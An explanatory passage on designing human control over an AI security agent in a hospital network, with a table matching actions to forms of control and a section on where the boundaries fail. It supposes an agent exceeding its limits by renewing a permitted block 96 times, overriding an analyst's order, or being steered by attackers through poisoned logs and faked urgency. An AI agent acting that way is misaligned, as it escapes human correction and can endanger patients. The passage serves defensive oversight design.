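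The hospital can choose a form of control for each action by asking whether staff could undo it, how urgent it is, and how easily an attacker could influence the decision.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Urgency | Exposure to attackers | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs for how an intruder got in | Nothing to undo | Moderate | High | Aligned, with read-only access |
| Block an office computer's outside connections for 15 minutes | Yes | High | High | Delegated, for up to three computers |
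| Move the monitoring feed to a standby server | Usually | Low, if done in advance | Low | Implicit, on the analyst's order |
| Disconnect server 12 | The disconnection, but not a missed alarm | High | High | Compliant, with the senior nurse's consent |
| Wipe an infected computer | No | Low | Moderate | Explicit, on an order signed by two people |

The agent can interpret the analyst's purpose freely when it searches the logs, because a misunderstanding changes nothing on the network. An attacker may still plant false information in the logs, so staff should check the agent's findings before acting on them. The agent can block an office computer without asking, because the block soon ends. When wiping a computer, it should follow instructions literally and erase only the machine that two people have named.

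This arrangement also gives people more time for the decisions that matter. If only 10 of the agent's 400 actions in an eight-hour shift need a person's approval, the reviewer has up to 48 minutes for each, compared with 72 seconds if all 400 do.

Disconnecting server 12 is the hardest case because it is urgent, exposed to attackers and potentially irreversible. No form of control handles it well during an attack. The hospital can make the decision easier by keeping a clean standby server ready, so that disconnecting server 12 no longer threatens the ward's monitoring.

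### Where the boundaries fail

The table is reliable only if the facts behind it are accurate. Blocking an office computer is easy to undo, but if a nurse has started using that computer to watch for alarms, the block may do permanent harm. The agent should not decide which row an action belongs in, because an attacker who controls the agent could then choose the weakest form of control. A separate program should assign actions to rows using the hospital's own records, and require consent for any action not listed.

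Urgency is probably the easiest of the three criteria for an attacker to fake. A noisy attack on one part of the network can make a disconnection elsewhere look urgent. Urgency should therefore determine how quickly a person has to respond, but not whether the agent needs consent.

An agent can also cross a boundary by repeating a permitted action. If it renews a 15-minute block 96 times, it cuts off a computer for a whole day without anyone's consent. The hospital needs to limit the total time blocked as well as the length of each block.

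Two forms of control may also apply to the same computer. Suppose the analyst orders the agent to unblock a computer that a doctor needs, and a minute later the agent uses its delegated powers to block it again. The hospital could let her order suspend those powers, but an intruder using her account could then stop the agent from blocking any computer he had infected. If the agent can override her order, she can't correct its mistakes. This is Yampolskiy's trade-off on a smaller scale, and the hospital could reduce it by requiring a second person to confirm her order.

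Staff may also lose track of which form of control applies. An analyst who has watched the agent isolate office computers all night may assume it will disconnect server 12 too. If the agent has instead sent a request for the senior nurse's consent to a phone that nobody is carrying, the intruder keeps moving while everyone believes someone else is dealing with him. The analyst's screen should show what the agent is waiting for and who must provide it.
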